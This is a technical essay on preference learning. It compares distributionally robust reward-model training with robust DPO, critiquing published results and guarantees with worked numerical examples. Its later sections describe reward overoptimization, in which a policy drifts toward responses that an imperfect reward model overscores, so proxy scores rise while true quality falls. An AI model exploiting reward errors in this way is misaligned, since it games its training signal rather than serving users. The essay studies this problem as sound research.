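# Distributionally robust reward models versus robust direct preference optimization

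## From human comparisons to a trained model, and what an ambiguity set adds

In preference learning, developers adjust a language model to people's judgments of its responses. This stage usually follows pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text, and fine-tuning on written demonstrations, which teaches it to answer requests. The judgments are comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate model that scores a response to a prompt, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate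 reward model. From here on, "the two-stage route" means RLHF and "the direct route" means DPO.

Both routes fit a model to a particular collection of human comparisons. After training, users bring different prompts, other people would choose differently, and the model writes responses that no annotator saw. Distributionally robust optimization, a technique from operations research, addresses such mismatches by training against the worst data within a set distance of the collected data. Developers can apply it to the reward model or to the DPO loss. Although the formulas look similar, the protection may differ because of how the ordinary, non-robust pipeline works.

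### Comparisons and rewards

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that marks one of them as preferred. We call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, chose one, and graded their preference from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

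People often disagree about such choices. When Rafailov and colleagues asked several people to judge the same pairs of summaries, the judges agreed with one another 65% of the time on pairs from two similarly good models and 87% of the time when one model was plainly worse. A useful model of labels therefore has to be probabilistic. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward:

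$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one with a reward higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Since only differences count, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. DPO makes use of this property.

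Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers fit a reward model by choosing the function $r$ that makes the collected labels most probable. This amounts to minimizing the reward-model loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons. The loss on a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label the annotator actually chose. A reward model that scores both responses equally incurs a loss of 0.69. If it puts the preferred response ahead by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the preferred response behind by 1 the loss rises to 1.31.

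### From rewards to a policy, and the DPO shortcut

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

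The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

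This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy takes each probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by an exponential in the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt had only two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the rarer one had a reward higher by 2. The optimal policy would give the rarer response a probability of 65% with $\beta = 1$ and 93% with $\beta = 0.5$. The formula is hard to use directly for real language because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the optimal policy by reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly draws responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the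 policy.

DPO gets around $Z(x)$ in three lines:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

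The top line is the optimal-policy formula solved for the reward. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards. Substituting this difference into the reward-model loss gives the last line, where the policy is what we fit. Here $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ serves as the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

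So DPO minimizes the same kind of loss used to train the reward model, on the same comparisons, but with a policy in place of the scoring function. The two-stage route then uses reinforcement learning, which samples new responses and scores them with the reward model. Standard DPO samples no new responses, and its loss depends only on those in the data set.

### The worst case over an ambiguity set

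Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the collected comparisons. Distributionally robust optimization replaces this average by the worst one that any distribution in a chosen set could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a comparison, $\theta$ is the parameters being trained, $\ell$ is the loss on one comparison, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place it between two older approaches, stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution, and robust optimization, which optimizes for the worst single outcome and can be far too cautious.

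Most ambiguity sets in preference learning are balls centred on the training data, with a radius $\rho$ that limits how far a distribution in the set may lie from the centre. The simplest distance to use is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a finite list of comparisons, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in weight, so a radius of $\rho$ lets an imaginary adversary move up to a share $\rho$ of the total weight. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses this distance with both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss.

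Four comparisons are enough to show what the adversary does. Suppose a reward model has these losses on them, and the radius is 0.25:

| Comparison | Loss | Weight in the data | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average loss | | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The adversary takes all the weight from A, where the loss is smallest, and gives it to D, where it is largest. The robust loss is 1.0 against an ordinary average of 0.65. At a radius of 0.5 the adversary would empty B as well and the loss would reach 1.3. At 0.75 only D would be left. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the general rule for small radii: the worst case exceeds the ordinary average by the radius times the gap between the largest and smallest loss, here 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35.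 (They define the distance without the half, so this radius would be 0.5 in their notation.)

Robust training therefore makes performance more even across comparisons but worsens the average. It can even favor a reward model that has learned nothing. Such a model scores every response the same, so its loss is 0.69 on all four comparisons. Its average is slightly worse than 0.65, but reweighting can't raise its loss, so its robust loss is also 0.69. At any radius above about 0.03, including 0.25, the robust criterion would rank it above the model in the table. The criterion also doesn't account for why D has a high loss. D may represent a kind of request that is rare in the data but common among users, in which case doubling its weight is right. It may equally be an annotator's mistake.

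The shape of the ambiguity set matters as much as its size. A plain total variation ball contains distributions that put weight on comparisons nobody collected. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version that excludes these distributions. The adversary can then only reweight comparisons already in the data, as is also the case with a set built on the KL divergence from the data. A set built on Wasserstein distance lets the adversary alter the examples themselves, with larger changes using up more of the allowed distance. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says of robust DPO: "The ambiguity set, not only its radius, defines the protected shift." Gotoh and colleagues show that a solution that is robust under one set can be more fragile than the ordinary solution when measured by another. An ambiguity set can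 also contain reward functions close to the learned one instead of distributions of comparisons, as in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Three things that can shift

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) writes the distribution of comparisons as the product of three probabilities: that of the prompt, that of the response pair given the prompt, and that of the label given both. This makes it easier to say what changes between training and use.

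The mix of prompts and response pairs can change even if people's preferences stay the same. For example, the training data may be mostly casual chat, while users of the deployed model ask mostly programming questions. If the data include some programming questions, reweighting can imitate this change by giving them more weight.

The labels can change too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise, fatigue and annotation interface design among the influences on a judgment, and adds that annotators' standards drift over time. One user welcomes a detailed answer that another finds verbose. Reweighting handles this variation badly, because if every pair in the data has a single label, no choice of weights can reverse it. Jian and Yang therefore define a separate ambiguity set for labels, in which the adversary may change each label's probability by a limited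 amount. In the example, reversing the label on A would raise its loss from 0.1 to 2.35, because the reward model is so confident there, while reversing D would lower its loss. A label adversary therefore gains most by reversing A, the comparison that a reweighting adversary discards.

Finally, the trained policy produces responses unlike those in the data. Training itself causes this shift, even if users and annotators never change, and the shift grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data of the old kind does not fix it. A reward model of limited capacity learns the best fit to human preferences on responses from the starting model. After some updates, the best fit on the policy's current responses is generally a different reward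 model. Scores from the old one keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimization.

They retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, as judged by a stronger reward model used in place of people. Only part of the gain came from retraining. In a separate single run, PPO won 60% of the time, the full method won 72%, and a version that kept the old reward model but measured the KL penalty from a more recent policy won 67.5%. Meta's approach was more expensive. According to *Llama 2*, the developers collected fresh comparisons from the latest model before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar responses.

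Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it can still go wrong on responses outside the data. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set the probability of each response freely. In this case, some policies that minimise the DPO loss place nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data. Reweighting the collected pairs cannot add these responses, however large the radius of the ambiguity set. Jian and Yang keep the distribution of pairs fixed in their ambiguity set because an offline data set determines the pairs. This is reasonable for describing the training loss, but it leaves out the responses that the trained policy will write.

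Experiments that isolate one shift suggest the distinction matters in practice. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated English prompts or responses into French, Spanish and German and measured how often a reward model still picked the preferred summary. Its accuracy was 72.3% on the originals, 70.3% with translated prompts and 65.7% with translated responses. Translation only crudely approximates how reinforcement learning changes a policy's output, and the reward model was small by present standards, but the result fits the concern about unfamiliar responses.

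How the two routes compare also depends on the type of distribution shift. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model both when the prompts changed and when the responses changed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that implicit rewards were less robust than explicit ones to changes in a response's tokens, but did as well or better when the subject area changed.

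Many other tests change several things at once. Mandal and colleagues train on one collection of comparisons and test on other data sets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examined several preference data sets of the kind that such tests use and found that they differ in prompts, in the source and style of responses, and in labeling rules, so a drop in accuracy from one to another can't be traced to a single cause. An improvement on such a test is welcome, but it does not show whether the method handles a new mix of comparisons, different labels, or the responses that training itself brings about. This limit applies to robust reward models and robust DPO losses, and also to alternatives that need less compute, such as averaging several reward models or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

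## Training the reward model against the worst reweighting of the comparisons

In the two-stage route, developers can first introduce an adversary when they train the reward model. Mandal and colleagues (ICML 2026) want a language model to keep its quality when the mix of user prompts changes. They minimize the reward model's worst-case loss over an ambiguity set, which is a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ around the training comparisons. This changes only the weight of each comparison during training, so the result is still an ordinary reward model.

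### One training step

Finding the worst reweighting of 400,000 comparisons would require the loss on every one of them before each update. Mandal and colleagues let the adversary work inside a minibatch instead, the small random sample that a training step processes. For a minibatch of $n$ comparisons with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the step finds the weights

$$q^\star=\arg\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i q_i=1,\;\;\tfrac12\sum_i\Big|q_i-\tfrac1n\Big|\le\rho$$

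and then moves the reward model's parameters $\omega$ a little way down the weighted gradient, $\omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\sum_i q_i^\star\nabla\ell_i(\omega)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The next step draws a new minibatch and computes new weights. Mandal and colleagues use a general-purpose convex solver for the weights, although with total variation distance sorting is enough, because the adversary simply moves an amount $\rho$ from the easiest comparisons to the hardest one.

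This matters more in a small minibatch than the formula suggests. The reported setup puts 16 comparisons on each GPU. If the adversary reweights only those 16, each starts with 6% of the weight. At a radius of 0.2, the adversary removes the three easiest comparisons and raises the hardest to 26%. At 0.4 the hardest has 46%, and above 0.94 it has all the weight and alone determines the update. Pooling the minibatches of all eight GPUs would barely help, since the hardest of 128 comparisons would still get 21% at a radius of 0.2.

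Hard comparisons already have larger gradients under the ordinary loss, and the adversary's extra weight multiplies them. The gradient from a comparison is proportional to $1-\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.10 for a comparison with a loss of 0.1 and 0.78 for one with a loss of 1.5.

### A guarantee with a gap

Mandal and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are a linear function of fixed features with bounded weights, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps on minibatches of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, bring the robust loss within order $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features, and for them Mandal and colleagues expect convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss.

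The proof has a problem even in the linear case. A minibatch can miss a rare, hard comparison, and then the adversary cannot put weight on it. The worst-case loss averaged over minibatches is therefore lower than the worst-case loss over all the data, and the theorem needs a bound on the difference. Mandal and colleagues give the bound $3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{(4+\log n)/n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. Their derivation assumes that the $L_1$ norm of a function on the unit interval bounds its $L_2$ norm, but in fact the $L_2$ norm bounds the $L_1$ norm.

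The true difference can also exceed the formula's limit. Suppose one comparison in a million has loss $B$ and all the others have loss zero. At a radius of 0.2, the worst case over the full data is about $0.2B$, because the adversary can put 0.2 of the weight on the rare comparison. But 99% of minibatches of 10,000 comparisons don't contain it and have zero loss. The true difference is then almost $0.2B$, while the formula allows only $0.15B$.

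The minibatch technique comes from *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), which proves limits of this kind for other ambiguity sets. For conditional value at risk, the average loss on the worst share $\alpha$ of the data, the limit loosens as $\alpha$ shrinks. A total variation adversary gives all its extra weight to the worst comparison, which corresponds to letting $\alpha$ go to zero, where the limit no longer restricts anything. In practice the flaw changes little, because the formula was already uninformative at realistic sizes. With 128 comparisons and a radius of 0.2, it allows a difference of $1.1B$, more than the largest possible loss, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

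### Results on RewardBench

For the main experiment, Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a two-billion-parameter chat model from Google, on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large pool of preference data sets. They used the training settings from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) without further tuning. They tested the models on RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt and measures how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors from five runs.

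| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

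At the best radius, 0.2, the average rises by 0.6 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.6, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Reasoning rises by 4.6 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is suggestive. The best-established change at this radius is the 2.5-point fall in Chat-Hard, which contains many deliberately misleading pairs; its standard error is 0.7. Choosing 0.2 also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Mandal and colleagues compared six radii on the same benchmark that they report.

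Their appendix includes a direct measure of the noise. For each of two further experiments, they trained an ordinary reward model, without an adversary, on data that excluded hh-rlhf, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two models should be equivalent, but one averaged 73.6 and the other 73.0, a difference as large as the gain from robust training.

Mandal and colleagues single out Reasoning and say that it isn't clear in advance why worst-case training should help there. Half of the Reasoning score comes from one mathematics subset and half from six programming languages. In the one run for which they list the subsets, accuracy at a radius of 0.2 rose from 47.7 to 61.7 on mathematics and from 82.8 to 83.9 on average across the programming languages. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from mathematics, where the ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing.

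The Reasoning score also changes a lot without any adversary. Yang and colleagues, also using Gemma-2B-it and 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, raised it from 65.3 to 77.4 with label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, and to 72.5 by requiring a margin between the two responses' scores. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and only 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing raised it from 57.9 to 79.7, while the margin lowered it to 43.6. Since simple changes to the loss can change the score this much, a gain of 4.6 points is weak evidence for worst-case training in particular.

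### Why the large radii are hard to read

The five-run averages collapse at a radius of 0.4 and fall below chance at 1.0, but the single run with the detailed subsets does not show this decline. Its overall average is 74.6 at 0.4 and 73.4 at 1.0, compared with 71.7 for ordinary training, and its programming scores stay near 80 or above at both radii.

Both results can be true if large radii make training unstable. A standard error of 8.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs. If the detailed run was one of the five, the other four averaged about 40 at a radius of 1.0. Some runs would then have produced a good reward model and others one that tended to prefer the worse response. Such variation would be expected when only one or a few comparisons determine each update. The instability may be worse for a developer than a predictable decline, since a developer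 who trained one model per radius could choose a radius of 0.4 and get a very different model the next time.

With the larger Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base, no radius improved the average score. In single runs, the average was 79.3 with ordinary training, 77.6 at a radius of 0.1, 78.8 at 0.2 and 69.1 at 0.4. Chat-Hard fell again, from 61.4 to 56.1 at a radius of 0.2. At 0.4, accuracy on the programming languages fell from around 92 to between 54 and 63, a drop large enough to be clear even from a single run.

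Mandal and colleagues also tried the chi-squared distance, which penalizes the squared change in each weight, so the adversary gains more by spreading its extra weight over several hard comparisons. Without hh-rlhf in the training data, this version's average rose from 73.0 to 74.5 at a radius of 0.2, a larger gain than total variation produced on that data. Total variation went from 73.6 to 73.7 at a radius of 0.2, although radii under the two distances are not comparable. But chi-squared also failed abruptly, with the average falling to 67.5 at 0.3 and 56.5 at 0.4. At 0.4, the reward model chose the correct program only 18% to 26% of the time, so it had learned to prefer incorrect ones. Each result comes from a single run.

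On two other data sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, total variation at a radius of 0.2 changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Together, the results suggest that a small radius is mostly harmless for a 2B model and perhaps slightly useful, but they don't yet show a dependable improvement.

### When the hardest comparisons are mistakes

Worst-case training gives more weight to examples with high losses, on the assumption that they are worth protecting. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that it can do poorly when many of those examples are bad data. They trained small networks on 5,049 records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and worst-case training was less accurate and more erratic than ordinary training. After they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, worst-case training became stable. When they flipped 20% of the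 labels in the cleaned data, worst-case training deteriorated again, while ordinary training was hardly affected.

Estimates of how often preference labels are wrong differ widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error detector over several data sets. It flagged 39% of the examples in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection, but under 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labeled set. They treat each response as a separate example, so a decent answer that lost to a better one can look mislabeled. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, used a different method on the Anthropic comparisons and classed only 1.2% as corrupted. In the single runs of Mandal and colleagues, leaving out the Anthropic collection raised the ordinary model's average from 71.7 to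 73.0 or 73.6. Keeping it and training at a radius of 0.2 gave 73.3. These results are consistent with the collection being noisy, although leaving it out also changes the mix of prompts.

Bukharin and colleagues build the possibility of a wrong label into the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison $i$ gets its own correction $\delta_i$, and training pays a penalty $\lambda$ for every unit of correction:

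$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_i\big)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big]$$

If the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, explaining the label with a correction adds less to the training loss than changing the rewards to fit it. For a given reward model, the best correction has a closed form, $\delta_i=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})),\,0\}$, so the method adds almost no computation. Substituting this correction into the gradient limits each comparison's weight to at most $\lambda$.

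Trimming is a blunter remedy. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the reward model is trained only on the share of comparisons it fits best and ignores the rest. Two of the paper's authors, Mandal and Radanović, later worked on the worst-case method. The four comparisons from the earlier example, with losses from 0.1 to 1.5, show how differently these methods treat the same data. Each entry is a comparison's rounded share of the total pull on the reward model.

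| Comparison | Loss | Ordinary training | Worst case, radius 0.25 | Corrections, λ = 0.4 | Trimming the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 6% | 0% | 8% | 11% |
| B | 0.3 | 16% | 11% | 22% | 30% |
| C | 0.7 | 31% | 22% | 35% | 59% |
| D | 1.5 | 48% | 67% | 35% | 0% |

The methods differ most in how they treat D. If D is a rare request, trimming discards data from the users whom worst-case training was meant to protect. But if it is a mistake, two thirds of the update in worst-case training comes from that mistake. Zhai and colleagues combine the two methods by discarding a chosen share of the examples with the highest losses and applying worst-case reweighting to the rest. This made worst-case training more stable on their three data sets, none of which contains preference comparisons. The combined method still requires a guess at how many examples are bad, and it can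 discard examples from a small group of unusual users.

Simulations support modelling corrupted labels better than theory does. Bukharin and colleagues prove that, when corrupted comparisons are few enough, the learned rewards approach the true ones as quickly as they would on clean data. Their proof averages the loss over $n$ comparisons and sets the penalty to $1/n$. At that setting, a nonzero correction always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so every correction is zero and the theorem applies equally to ordinary training.

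Their experiments do separate the two. They trained simulated robots on comparisons with added mistakes and measured the return relative to training on the true reward. With moderately noisy labels, corrections raised the relative return from 0.67 to 0.85 on one task and from 0.41 to 0.65 on another. When they flipped many of the clearest comparisons, the corrected version still did better than the uncorrected one but reached only 0.16 to 0.26. Their language-model experiments use a version for DPO and do not test a separate reward model.

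Another approach changes the loss function. In a symmetric loss, the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse add up to a constant $c$. If annotators reverse each label with probability $e$, the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z)+e\,\ell(-z)=(1-2e)\,\ell(z)+e\,c$$

where $z$ is the difference in reward. For any $e$ below one half, the same reward model minimizes this as would minimize the loss on clean labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, with one test on pairs of handwritten digits in which the digit itself is the reward. The argument assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be reversed, whereas people make more mistakes when two responses are close.

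Pan and colleagues try to tell mislabeled responses from rare ones by looking at similar texts. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each labeled response with the reward model's predictions for all the responses in the minibatch. A match is close if the two texts have similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples, choosing the closest matches, and trains on those. A response whose label contradicts the predictions for similar responses tends to drop out, while an unusual response with a consistent label has a better chance of staying.

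Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three fairly clean data sets and tested on untouched labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.062 for the best competing method. The best $\kappa$ was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, but developers seldom know that share. SelectiveRM predicts a score for each response separately instead of fitting comparisons, so these results don't transfer directly to the Bradley-Terry setting. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when mistakes follow a consistent pattern. For example, if most annotators favored long answers regardless of quality, similar texts would carry the same bias.

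Benchmarks such as RewardBench may not reveal much of this damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained ordinary reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Accuracy barely changed over much of that range, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a two-billion-parameter one. Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap because it weighs rewards against the KL penalty.

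### What the guarantee covers

All the methods so far choose among responses developers have already collected. Other methods try to prepare the reward model for new responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), reinforcement learning trains a generator to write responses that the reward model scores incorrectly, which are then added to the training data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the reference policy, and that a language model judge preferred their responses.

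Yang and colleagues start from an objective in which the reward model faces an adversarial policy. Without adding data, they derive from it a simple extra task that requires the model to keep its ability to generate text while it learns to score. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and 400,000 comparisons, the best version of this method raised the RewardBench average from 76.3 to 79.5, whereas worst-case reweighting brought no gain on that base model. The comparison is only rough because the two ordinary baselines differ by three points.

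Worst-case reweighting has a narrower guarantee. Suppose programming makes up 5% of the training comparisons but 25% of users' requests, and the comparisons within each subject are distributed the same way in both mixes. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.2. If a reward model is trained at that radius, its average loss on the users' mix will be no higher than its robust loss on the training data, provided the data represent both subjects well. This helps a developer who expects demand to shift between kinds of request that annotators have already covered.

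The guarantee doesn't extend to RewardBench, whose response pairs lie outside the training data, so any improvement there depends on how the network happens to generalize. The guarantee also covers only the loss on pairs. It doesn't limit the score the reward model can give a response that was never compared with another, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning will keep producing such responses as long as they score well.

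## What happens to the reward model's robustness during reinforcement learning

In the second stage, reinforcement learning shifts probability toward the responses that the reward model scores highest, including responses that annotators never compared. A single score that is far too high can undo the robustness gained in the first stage.

### A high score on a response nobody compared

If a response appears in no comparison, its learned reward could be 6, 60 or −60 and the loss would stay the same, no matter how the adversary reweights the data.

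Suppose the reference policy gives such a response a probability of 0.01, the reward model scores it at 6 and every other response at 0, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy then gives it a probability of

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{6}}{0.01\,e^{6}+0.99}=\frac{4.03}{5.02}\approx 0.80$$

This calculation does not use the true reward. Even if the response is worthless, the policy produces it four times out of five, and the average learned reward rises from 0.06 to 4.8. The policy has improved if the response is excellent.

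The total variation distance between the reference policy's responses and the trained policy's is 0.79. For pairs of responses, which are what the reward model trains on, the distance is 0.94, because a pair drawn from the reference policy has a 98% chance of not containing the response, compared with 4% for a pair drawn from the trained policy. A radius of 0.2 is far too small to cover this shift. Such a gap in the data also arises easily when annotators see only one pair per prompt, since that pair has a 98% chance of omitting the response.

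A larger $\beta$ limits the damage. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 would lower the response's probability to 0.17, but it would also halve the influence of every accurate reward. At $\beta=1$, the learned reward would have to stay below about 3.3 to keep the policy's shift within 0.2, and the robust loss does not enforce this limit.

One could let the adversary add the missing comparison, but it would then have to supply the label too. If it can choose either label, the reward model minimizes its worst-case loss by giving the unfamiliar response the same score as the others. This would remove the exploit, but it would also discard anything the reward model had correctly inferred about responses outside the data.

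The example shows a kind of error that the guarantee doesn't rule out, but not how often reward models make it. Reward models generalize from similar responses and give many unfamiliar responses sensible scores. However, reinforcement learning favors responses whose scores are too high.

### Overoptimization in a controlled setting

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human annotators. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.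 As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fits the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so policies could move further before the gold score turned down. More comparisons helped as well, although below about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance.

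Random noise in the rewards can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

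In their setup, the KL penalty did less than the example above might suggest. It acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well. This is somewhat encouraging for methods that lower the loss, but the finding concerns the ordinary average loss, and they tested it only by choosing the best of 1,000 responses from an unchanged policy.

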